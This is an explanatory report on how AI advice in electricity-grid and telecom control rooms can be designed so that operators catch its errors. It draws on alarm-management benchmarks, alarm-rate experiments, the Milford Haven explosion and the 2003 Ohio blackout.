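# Designing AI advice in control rooms so that operators can catch its errors

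## What do control room operators do, and where does AI advice come in?

Small teams of operators supervise electricity grids and telecom networks from control rooms day and night. They watch the state of the network on screens, switch equipment remotely and direct other people by phone. At PJM, the company that coordinates one region's high-voltage grid, one such team manages the flow of power for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., according to the company's fact sheet *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026).

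Network owners, laboratories and software companies are now building AI tools for these operators. AI advice is any diagnosis, forecast, warning, summary or proposed action that such a tool gives an operator, who then decides whether to act on it. Some advice will be wrong, some will be based on old data, and the tool will sometimes fail to give a warning when it should. Whether the operator notices these problems depends partly on how the tool presents its advice and on what else the operator can see and check.

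### At the desk

The control room of a mid-sized transmission company, which runs the high-voltage lines between power stations and local networks, may hold only three people. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) shows a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor in front of a wall-sized diagram of the system. Larger organisations split the work further. At PJM, a power dispatcher looks after the transmission lines and their voltage, while a generation dispatcher keeps supply equal to demand. A master coordinator forecasts load and schedules the next day's generation, a reliability engineer studies the next day's outages, and the shift supervisor is responsible for all of this work. PJM runs two control rooms at once, with a permanent video link, a common phone system and a shared electronic log, so that either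 room can take over from the other (PJM, 2023).

Operators spend much of a shift watching the loading of lines and transformers, voltages, the output of power stations, and the weather. When something approaches a limit, they try the free remedies first. They switch capacitors and reactors (devices that raise or lower local voltage), change the voltage settings of generators, or take a line in or out of service. If that fails, they change which power stations run and how much they generate, which costs money because it departs from the cheapest schedule. The last resort is cutting off customers, known as load shedding.

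Operators rarely do this work alone. North America has about 180 transmission operators and, above them, 18 reliability coordinators, each of which monitors a whole region and can give orders. Anderson and colleagues describe a routine in which a transmission operator works out a remedy, tests it and submits it to the coordinator for approval. Operators also call neighbouring control rooms and field crews, who may have to drive to a substation and turn a crank by hand. During a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022, operators at both levels talked continuously by phone, comparing equipment ratings and system configurations before each action. They also agreed to cut 500 MW of demand before any more lines failed, because their studies showed that the next failures could spread.

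US operators mostly come from field work, or from running reactors and ship's power in the navy. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work for the French transmission company RTE, describe French operators as highly trained engineers in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. Anderson and colleagues find that US operators usually consider one action at a time rather than comparing several. An experienced operator recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of an action, runs it forward mentally, and checks it in a simulation if time allows. The operator thinks of another action only if the first fails these checks. An AI recommendation that arrives early could therefore replace the operator's own first idea.

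Work in a telecom network operations centre is much the same. First-line staff watch a list of alarms from radio masts, fibre links, routers and their power supplies. Within the limits of their procedures, they can restart equipment, reroute traffic or undo a recent settings change, and they pass harder faults to specialist engineers. They also phone field technicians, equipment makers, other carriers and the local electricity company. But routers automatically send traffic around many failures, so operators spend less time preventing overloads and more time diagnosing faults. A single cut fibre can raise alarms from every device that depended on it, and staff have to trace those alarms back to the cut.

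### From sensors to the N-1 check

A grid operator's screen shows a reconstruction of the grid, built in several steps. First, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects breaker positions, flows and voltages from substations; it also carries switching commands back. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. SCADA feeds the energy management system, a suite of programs for monitoring and controlling the grid. One program compares measurements with limits and fills the alarm list. An alarm alerts the operator to a condition that needs a timely response.

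Another program, the state estimator, combines the measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every connection point. According to NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), guidance from the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, its purpose is to give other programs a consistent picture to start from. The most important of those is contingency analysis, which checks what would go out of limits if a given line, transformer or generator were lost. The program removes one element from the model, recalculates the flows, records any limits exceeded, restores the element and moves to the next. For a region as large as the western United States, one run may cover more than 9,000 cases. NERC requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a run that fails.

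The check is based on the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose three identical lines bring power to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. If the city draws 180 MW, each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is safe. If the city draws 210 MW, each line carries 70 MW and every reading is within limits, but the grid already breaks the rule because losing one line would push the other two to 105 MW each.

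When *n* identical parallel lines each run at a fraction *x* of their limit, losing one raises the rest to *x* × *n*/(*n* − 1). With three lines, *x* must therefore stay below about 67%. If line C is out for maintenance, the maximum drops to 50% per line, or 100 MW in total.

The screen can therefore look healthy when the grid is not if the model has the wrong number of lines, and contingency analysis can be wrong if it starts from incorrect breaker positions. Anderson and colleagues list further weaknesses. The standard version calculates the steady state after a failure and assumes that the grid reaches it without violent swings. It also generally leaves in service equipment that would trip because of the first failure, so it can understate a cascade. If the program cannot solve a case, the operator usually phones an operations engineer to ask whether the model is faulty or the grid is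 close to collapse. If the tools fail completely, NERC's guidance is for the transmission operator to use the reliability coordinator's tools and, if all telemetry is lost, to send staff to critical substations to read the values there.

### What the operator needs to know, and where a machine can help

Researchers call the operator's side of this work situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what is likely to happen next (projection). The idea comes from Mica Endsley, who argued in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (1995) that awareness includes the ability to predict what will happen. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* notes that each level depends on those below it.

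A training screen that Anderson and colleagues reproduce illustrates perception, comprehension and projection. One of the three lines between Seattle and Renton is shown in white, meaning it is out of service, and the other two are at about 70% of their limits. Reading those values is perception. Comprehension is realising that two lines are carrying the load of three. Projection is working out that if one more line fails, the last must carry 70% + 70% = 140% of its limit, will trip, and may start a blackout. The operator then opens the contingency display, which gives an overload of 34.8%, close to the mental estimate of 40%. An operator who can do that sum has an independent check on any software, including AI. The sum works well for two parallel lines, but Anderson and colleagues warn that quantifying an action's effects becomes very difficult when the grid is in an unusual state, which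 is also when operators would most want advice.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual framework for describing the machine's role. It separates four functions: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to any degree, independently of the others. In a grid control room, SCADA already does nearly all the gathering, and the state estimator and contingency analysis do much of the interpreting. Some actions are also carried out automatically. Protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment, and a feedback loop adjusts generators to hold the grid's frequency. Operators still do most of the work of choosing which action to take.

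AI advice mostly comes in when operators interpret a situation and when they choose an action. An operator given a wrong interpretation still has to think of an action, and may notice while doing so that the interpretation doesn't fit. With a wrong recommendation, the AI has already chosen the action, so the operator has less opportunity to catch the error.

### AI advice in late 2026

AI is in regular use for the forecasts and paperwork that accompany control desk work. Most of what operators and researchers have published about AI at the desk itself describes plans, funded projects and prototypes.

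Forecasting is the clearest case of an AI tool in operation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI supports demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes headlines about a partnership between Google and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper on AI-driven forecasting, and about a New York audit of utilities' AI use that warns of "growing dependency". The studies of the coming evening depend on forecasts, but forecasts are easy to overlook as advice because they may appear on the operator's screen as ordinary numbers.

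The use of AI in outage planning is less advanced. PJM's chief strategy officer lists outage planning among the things AI tools can do for the company, along with forecasting, checking whether power stations follow instructions, and operator training. The tool PJM has deployed, HyperQ, is used outside the control room to review applications from developers who want to connect new power stations. Khan (2026) rules out autonomous operation in real-time work and writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

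AI advice would affect operators' decisions most directly when they manage congestion. A grid is congested when flows exceed a limit, or would exceed one after a failure that the N-1 rule covers. In 2020, Marot and colleagues argued for an assistant because operators supervised dozens of screens, searched for remedies by hand and had few tools that recommended anything. Five years later, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, a group that includes staff of RTE and the Dutch grid company TenneT, described nearly the same working day in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025) and still presented the congestion assistant as a proposal. Since 2024, TenneT has described its own tool, GridOptions, for congestion expected the next day. Anderson and colleagues also knew of few if any machine learning tools for contingency analysis in utility control rooms in 2024. They blamed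 the constantly changing layout of the grid, which makes valid training data hard to produce.

Assistants based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are at the prototype stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a prototype that connects such a model to RTE's grid simulator. A user asks for a study in plain words, a planning program breaks it into steps for approval, and other programs run the simulator and summarise the results. The simulator calculates the power flows, so the language model does not have to invent them, but the model does choose what to run and what to report. The full results can also be too long for the model to process, so the software filters out limit violations that it classes as non-binding and keeps the detail available on request. A faulty filter could hide a real warning.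 The prototype completed N-1 studies on standard test networks and on RTE's full-size grids, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured its accuracy or tried it with users. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

In telecoms, the obvious use is fault diagnosis, where software would group a burst of alarms and name the likely cause. There is less evidence from telecoms control rooms than from grid control rooms. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI that plans and acts in several steps across four fields, including communication networks and power systems. It describes such systems as increasingly proposed for these fields, which does not show that operators depend on them. It finds inadequate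 human oversight and a lack of standard tests of trustworthiness in all four fields.

Operators seem to want help but to be wary of it. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential now that supply has become more volatile. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because earlier projects had left them with too many tools. Fifteen operators are too few to represent the profession, but their wariness fits what Anderson and colleagues report from the United States, where operators distrust new technology and demand extreme consistency from it.

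### The errors an operator would have to catch

In the three-line example, it is 15:00, line C is out for maintenance until midnight, and A and B carry 40 MW each. If either were lost, the other would carry 80 MW, which is within its limit. But by 17:30 the total flow into the city will pass 100 MW, and at 19:00 it will reach 120 MW. From 17:30 on, the loss of one line would overload the other. A small power station in the city could supply 30 MW and bring the peak down to 90 MW, but it needs two hours to start, so the operator must decide by 15:30 whether to use it. Mussi and colleagues call this deadline the "last time to decide", which is the time by which a remedy must work minus the time it takes to put in place.

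Good advice would be to start the city station by 15:30, because line C is out of service and, if line A or B failed this evening, the other would be overloaded. The advice could fail in five ways.

| Error | What the tool displays | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Start a power station at the far end of the lines | The city still draws 120 MW over two lines, so the danger remains |
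| Wrong diagnosis | The rising flow on line B is a meter fault; send a technician | The flow is real and still growing |
| Missing warning | Nothing | The overload risk begins at 17:30 |
| Stale data | Shut down another city station, now supplying 30 MW, to save money | The tool's data still show line C in service; the peak would be 150 MW over two lines |
| Sound action, false explanation | Start the city station, because voltage in the city will be low | Voltage is fine; the reason is the possible loss of a line |

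Acting on a wrong recommendation, a wrong diagnosis or outdated advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because no warning came is an error of omission.

The wrong action is probably the easiest to catch, since a simulation of the evening would show no improvement. Operators can catch the wrong diagnosis by checking whether the power flowing into a connection point equals the power flowing out, a habit that Anderson and colleagues describe. If the two totals match when the suspect meter's reading is included, the meter is probably accurate.

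Errors caused by stale data are harder to catch. If the AI tool and the contingency analysis both take the position of line C's breakers from the same faulty record, their results will match, and an operator who checks one against the other will feel reassured. To find the mistake, the operator has to check the outage log or call the crew working on the line.

When the warning is missing, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check. Real-time contingency analysis tests current flows, which are safe at 15:30. The system that Anderson and colleagues describe first flags a problem when a failure would load a line to 95% of its rating. In this example, that happens shortly before 17:30, nearly two hours too late to start the city station. An operator who had studied the evening's conditions independently would have known in time, but operators have less reason to do that when a tool usually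 gives the warning. This is one way automation bias develops, which is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking.

The false explanation does no harm at first, because the station starts and the lines are safe. But an operator who believes the problem is low voltage may later switch in a capacitor, which is free, and shut the station down again. The overload risk would then return. Reviewers who checked only whether the operator took the right action at 15:30 would have recorded a success.

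The catch rate is the share of wrong or missing advice that operators notice before harm follows. It measures the operator and the tool together, whereas accuracy measures only the tool. Suppose that in one year a tool gives wrong advice 20 times and misses five warnings, and that operators notice 15 of these 25 errors in time. The catch rate is 60%, and ten errors get through. An improved version makes only 12 errors in a year, but operators have come to rely on it and notice just three, so the catch rate falls to 25%. The tool makes about half as many errors as before, but the grid is hardly any safer because nine still get through.

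The rate is difficult to measure on a working desk. If lines A and B both happen to hold that evening, the missing warning leaves no trace, so nobody counts it. Even when someone later suspects an error, it may be impossible to trace. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A trustworthy figure therefore requires seeded errors, meaning wrong or missing advice that a trainer or researcher places on purpose, so that the total number of errors is known before anyone counts the ones operators caught.

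## How many alerts can an operator handle, and how were alarm systems repaired?

Operators at oil refineries and chemical plants received so many automatic alarms that they missed important ones. The industry has since worked out rough limits on how many alarms one person can handle and a procedure for removing the rest. Both can help designers decide how often an AI tool should interrupt a grid or telecom operator, and with which alerts.

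### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. One was a cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter fuels, and operators tried for hours to keep it running. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a five-hour "barrage of alarms" that ended in an explosion.

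HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not drain out. The excess escaped through the pressure-relief system into the pipework of the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded.

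HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds for the two operators at the controls. The alarms hid the simple fact that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. The operators could not easily see this on their screens either, because the graphics gave no overview of the process. They kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

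Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes the investigators' recommendations on alarms. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and there should be no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. Plant safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. HSE also asked for displays that compare the material entering a process with the material leaving it. Grid operators use the same kind of check when they compare power flowing into and out of a connection point.

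HSE's later guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, credits a low-integrity alarm function, including the operator's response, with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. A designer should therefore expect the alarm or the response to fail at least one in ten times the alarm is needed.

Alarms can also lose their value without a flood. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, operators there routinely ignored the 300 to 400 alarms they received each day, an average of only two or three every ten minutes. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, add that the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits, so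 an alarm no longer meant that anything unusual had happened.

### Why there were so many alarms

On an old control panel, every alarm needed a lamp, a cable and wall space, which gave engineers a reason to leave out the less useful ones. On a computer, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit. Risktec's *No Need for Alarm?* attributes much of the growth in alarms to this ease. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform whose control system had more than 10,000 alarms on about 5,000 measuring points.

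The limits engineers chose made the problem worse. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues describe how engineers tended to give each measurement its own indication and set its limit for normal operation. When a unit starts up, shuts down or fails, dozens of measurements leave their normal range together, and each sets off an alarm. The operator therefore gets the most alarms when there is the least time to read them. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms.

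### The benchmarks and where they came from

Three documents contain the usual alarm targets. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compares the three sets of targets, which are nearly the same.

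| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | Fewer than 5; EEMUA allows up to 10 | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that occur | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from these shares |

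An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. It conventionally begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. A console that meets the 1% target can still spend about seven hours a month in flood.

These values come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the IEC revised its standard in 2022. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the main changes to the EEMUA guide are a clearer structure, terms that match the standards, and new material on remote sites. A company that writes a target into a contract should take it from the current text.

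The target of one alarm in ten minutes rests mostly on judgement. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a situation, correct it and see the measurement recover. The magazine Chemical Engineering argues that a person can handle about 150 alarms a day without neglecting other duties. Neither source gives experimental evidence that performance falls at two alarms in ten minutes.

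The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has more evidence behind it, though the evidence came after the limit was set. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) summarises a 2004 study in which researchers filmed operators dealing with plant upsets in a realistic simulator. They timed each kind of action and estimated that one alarm took about 49 seconds. At that rate, ten alarms take up 490 of the 600 seconds in ten minutes, or 82% of an operator's time. Earlier research on mental workload had advised against occupying people for more than 80% of their time, so ten alarms is almost exactly the limit. By the same estimate, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken two operators nearly two hours.

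Reising and Montgomery also checked whether real plants met the targets. They collected alarm records from 37 consoles at companies in the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of refining and chemical companies led by the control-system maker Honeywell. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and the median console averaged 1.77. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had one with more than 100. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse overall.

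Some of those companies objected that the targets were "devoid of context", because the same number applies to a small, simple unit and a large, complicated one, whatever the level of automation. The objection is even stronger for electricity and telecoms. IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the values to their own conditions, and the grid differs from a refinery because an overwhelmed refinery operator can shut the unit down, while a grid operator's nearest equivalent is to cut off customers.

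### What happened when researchers raised the alarm rate

Researchers at Louisiana State University used a simulated oil pipeline to test how many alerts an operator can handle. Pipeline control resembles grid work more than refining does, because one person supervises distant equipment through a SCADA system.

Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, gave 39 volunteers ten short scenarios with between one and 20 alarms in ten minutes. Half of the scenarios listed alarms by time and half grouped them by priority. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, written by two of the researchers, reports that the volunteers were students and that their response times were the same at one, two, five and ten alarms. At 20, performance dropped sharply, though less so when the display grouped alarms by priority.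 In a journal article of the same title (2015), the researchers recommended at most one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by priority.

*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) reports a second experiment, in which 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators handled 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes in one-hour sessions. The professionals coped with far higher rates. Their response times worsened significantly only between 25 and 30 alarms, when a queue of unanswered alarms began to form. According to Chemical Processing, they needed 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 26 seconds each, the 30 alarms that arrive every ten minutes take about 13 minutes to handle, which explains the queue. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

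The professionals also did part of the student experiment. They were no faster than the students at ten alarms in ten minutes, but about twice as fast at 20. It is therefore hard to predict from a quiet shift how an operator will perform in an alarm flood.

The limit of ten looks cautious next to these results, but the professionals only had to answer alarms. They did not have to phone a neighbouring control room, direct a field crew or write up a log, which take up much of a grid operator's time during a storm. The 49-second estimate came from a fuller simulation of plant work and is probably more realistic. There is good evidence that performance breaks down somewhere above ten alarms in ten minutes, but the exact point depends on the operator, the display and the other work.

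Display design has a less certain effect. Grouping alarms by priority helped the students. The professionals' small improvement was not statistically significant, although 80% of them preferred the grouped display. They had also seen few high-priority alarms, for which grouping may help most. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, compared three displays with 31 participants and found that a revised version of the grouped list gave the fastest and most accurate responses. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, studied both the display and the operator's strategy for using it, on the premise that existing alarm summaries do not fully meet operators' needs in a flood.

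### How to review one alarm

The main repair is alarm rationalization. A team reviews every alarm against written criteria and either removes it or records its cause, consequence, required response, time available to respond and priority. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says the aim is a system in which the operator believes that every alarm is valid and needs a response.

Suppose two transformers, T1 and T2, supply a district that draws 72 MW. Each can carry 60 MW continuously, and they normally share the load equally. If T1 fails, T2 has to carry all 72 MW, or 120% of its rating. Transformers heat up slowly, so assume T2 can do this for 30 minutes before it becomes too hot. These figures are illustrative. A real team would use the manufacturer's ratings, the air temperature and the load earlier in the day.

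An operator, a protection engineer, a control-system engineer and a facilitator might record the following for the alarm "T2 load above 100%".

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What could cause it? | T1 has failed, demand is unusually high, somebody has switched extra load onto T2, or the meter is faulty |
| What happens if nobody responds? | T2 overheats, its protection disconnects it and the district loses power |
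| What should the operator do? | Compare the reading with the flows on the outgoing lines, then move 15 MW to a neighbouring substation |
| How much time is there? | 30 minutes; the response takes about 15 |
| What is its priority? | Medium |

The response brings T2 down to 57 MW, a load it can carry indefinitely. It takes 15 minutes: two to notice and confirm the alarm, five to check that the neighbouring substation has spare capacity, and eight to do the switching. Under HSE's principle, the limit must leave enough time for the whole response before the situation gets worse, and this alarm does so with 15 minutes to spare.

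It would fail if a crew had to drive for 45 minutes to operate a switch by hand. Rewording the alarm or making it louder would not help, so the company would have to install a remote switch, transfer the load automatically, or run the substation so that losing T1 never left T2 above its rating.

Priority depends on how serious the consequence is and how soon the operator must act. A company sets the rules for priority in its alarm philosophy, the document containing its criteria for all alarms. In this example, the rules might reserve high priority for serious consequences less than ten minutes away. Without such rules, engineers tend to rate their own equipment's alarms as urgent. In a student dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, Guy (2016) found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times what the standard suggests. If a quarter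 of all alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose what to look at first.

The team then reviews the other alarms that would arrive when T1 failed. "T2 load above 80%" needs no response, because T2 can run at that level all year, so the team deletes it. "T2 cooling fans started" describes an automatic action, so the team moves it to the event log. "T1 disconnected" stays, since someone has to find out why. "T2 temperature high" stays too, but with a limit that T2 should reach only if the response fails or the cooling breaks down. The failure now sets off two alarms within minutes instead of five.

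Repeating this thousands of times takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre accepts that an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often without need, and carry out a full review if the figures remain poor. The team can test its proposals by applying them to the past month's alarm log and counting the alarms that would have remained. But a lower count doesn't show that an operator could respond to the alarm that matters most. Hunter and colleagues therefore devised a more detailed check for critical alarms. Its 35 statements follow the operator's work from noticing the alarm and keeping track of it among later ones to diagnosing the cause, planning and acting. Checking one alarm takes about 15 minutes. Checking 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, so the method is used only for critical alarms.

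### Do operators perform better with fewer alarms?

Alarm reviews often remove a large share of a plant's alarms, but there is much less evidence that operators then make better decisions. The most realistic test is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each worked through 16 simulated disturbances at the Halden research reactor project in Norway. One set of rules removed nuisance alarms and cut the total by about half. Adding a second set, which removed redundant alarms, brought the overall reduction to about three-quarters.

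The operators clearly preferred the largest cut in alarms and did not identify any important information that it had removed. Yet the cut had little effect on how well they controlled the plant, their workload or their situation awareness. The researchers attribute this to the good design of even the unreduced alarm system and to the crews' ability to find what they needed on other displays. Six crews are also too few to detect a modest benefit. We can't infer from this result what would happen at a badly designed desk, where a reduction would have more problems to correct.

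Stanton and colleagues argue that alarm reduction can do harm. They cite a 1989 experiment in which operators using a new system that suppressed 80% of alarms took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. They also cite a 1985 experiment that found no improvement. They reason that a seemingly redundant alarm may still help an operator follow events, so removing it leaves the operator with more searching to do. However, both experiments also changed the display, so the reduction in alarms may not have caused the results.

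In the transformer example, an operator who sees "T2 load above 100%" without "T2 cooling fans started" has reason to suspect that the fans have failed. If the fan message had been moved to a log that nobody watches, the operator would lose that clue, and the first sign of trouble would be the temperature alarm.

Stanton and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effects of the alarm rate and the share of alarms that were relevant. Forty-five people, none of them control room staff, sorted messages that arrived every one, four or eight seconds. Either 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the share of irrelevant messages did not affect detection. Each group had only five people, and even the slowest rate was 75 messages in ten minutes, far above any benchmark. The experiment was also too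 short to reproduce what happened at Longford, where operators learned over months or years that most alarms could be ignored.

Reducing the alarm rate is therefore better supported than removing irrelevant alarms for its own sake, and companies can do either without deleting the information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) is for companies trying to remove up to 90% of their alarms without losing situation awareness. It recommends considering more than the number of alarms, and includes a method for checking whether each high-priority alarm helps the operator respond. The nuclear operators wanted suppressed alarms kept off the main list but available on a separate display, so that they could confirm what had happened and trace the order of events.

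### An allowance for AI messages

The benchmarks cover only alarms, but an AI message also requires the operator to stop, read, judge and perhaps act, so it should count toward the same limit. A limit of one alarm in ten minutes allows six an hour, so an AI tool that sends six messages an hour leaves no room for alarms. The median console in Reising and Montgomery's survey already receives more than ten alarms an hour, so a company would have to remove alarms there before adding any AI messages. Counting AI messages this way is an inference from research on alarms, since none of the alarm-rate experiments included AI advice.

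Counting each AI recommendation as one alarm probably understates the operator's work. An operator can often confirm an alarm by looking at a second reading, but checking a recommendation may mean running a simulation and phoning a field crew. If a proper check takes five minutes, six recommendations an hour take up half the operator's time. Operators with other work to do will start skipping checks and will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, even if the advice is as good as before.

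During an alarm flood, there is no allowance left for AI messages. The professionals in the pipeline experiment kept up with high-priority alarms by neglecting the others. Under the same pressure, operators would probably neglect low-priority AI messages, and high-priority ones would take time away from urgent alarms. A tool should therefore hold back routine advice until the flood ends, unless the advice concerns the emergency. Using AI to filter or summarise the alarms is a separate proposal with its own risks, which a later section covers.

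A company can review AI messages much as it reviews alarms. In the earlier three-line example, line C is out for maintenance, and the operator must decide by 15:30 whether to start the city power station. Suppose the operator needs five minutes to confirm line C's status with the crew, ten to study the evening's flows and five to get the reliability coordinator's approval. The message must then arrive by 15:10. If it arrives at 15:25, the operator can either follow unchecked advice or let the deadline pass. HSE's rule about sufficient time is therefore stricter for AI advice, because the operator needs time to check the advice as well as carry it out.

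The review would also remove messages that require no response or repeat an alarm. "Demand is rising as forecast" belongs in a log, and "Line B is heavily loaded" should be merged with the alarm it repeats. Many of the remaining messages need not appear on the alarm list. EEMUA's current guide treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms, and advice about a decision several hours away fits better in one of those categories. If operators had to look for such advice among the alarms, they could miss the advice or an alarm.

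### Where AI advice differs from an alarm

An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a known limit. Advice is inferred from many measurements, a model of the grid and often a forecast, any of which may be wrong. The difference is one of degree, because a single reading can also be wrong, as at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a shut valve as open. But an operator usually has only one instrument to suspect when an alarm is false, whereas the screen may not show where to look when advice is wrong.

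Alarms and AI advice also call for different attitudes. Alarm rationalization tries to produce a list so reliable that operators respond to everything on it. An AI tool that operators trusted in the same way would be dangerous, because they would stop checking its advice. Removing useless messages is still worthwhile, as it leaves more time for the others. But the defined response to an AI recommendation should begin with a specific check, such as a call to the crew on line C, before any action. The record should also state what would happen if the operator followed the advice and it was wrong, which alarm reviews leave out. Starting the city station unnecessarily wastes some money, but shutting down another station on the basis of old data could overload a line, so advice to shut down a station needs a much more thorough check.

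An alarm system has a fixed list of alarms, so a team can review each one before it reaches an operator. An AI tool can produce combinations of words and actions that nobody has seen before, but a company could still review types of message, such as "start a generator" or "treat this reading as a meter fault", and stop the tool from sending any other type. This would sometimes block good advice, but without the restriction nobody can say in advance how an operator should check a message or whether there will be time to do so.

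An AI tool's silence is also harder to interpret than an alarm's. If the alarm for T2's load is quiet and the meter works, the load is below 100%. An AI tool may be quiet because it studied the evening and found no problem, because it used yesterday's outage list, or because it stopped running. The operator can tell which only if the screen shows when the tool last completed a study, which hours and failures the study covered, and how old its data were.

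## What happened when operators trusted tools that were silent or wrong?

In 2003 an alarm system in Ohio stopped working, and operators took the lack of alarms to mean that their grid was healthy. Staff at a pipeline company in 2010 and a mobile network in 2025 did receive alarms, but settled on a harmless explanation for them. Each time, other people had evidence of the real problem, and the control room took between 88 minutes and 17 hours to recognise it. None of the tools was a modern AI system, but the accidents are useful here because investigators recorded what the screens showed, who phoned, and how the operators interpreted this information.

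### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron.

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled at about 14:14 while processing a single alarm. New data then overflowed the memory set aside for it, and from then on no alarm reached the screens, the printer or the log. Most of the energy management system still worked, collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found each line failure by paging through their displays, but they had no reason to look, because nothing indicated that the alarms had stopped.

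At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line.

Each server failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its start-up checks showed every expected process running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms had come back.

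FirstEnergy's failed alarm program also led staff at AEP, the neighbouring utility, to doubt correct data. At 14:27 a line the two utilities shared touched a tree, disconnected and automatically reconnected. AEP phoned at 14:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP phoned again at 15:19, with confirmation from equipment at its own substation. The operator answered that FirstEnergy had no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat their own equipment's record as a "fluke".

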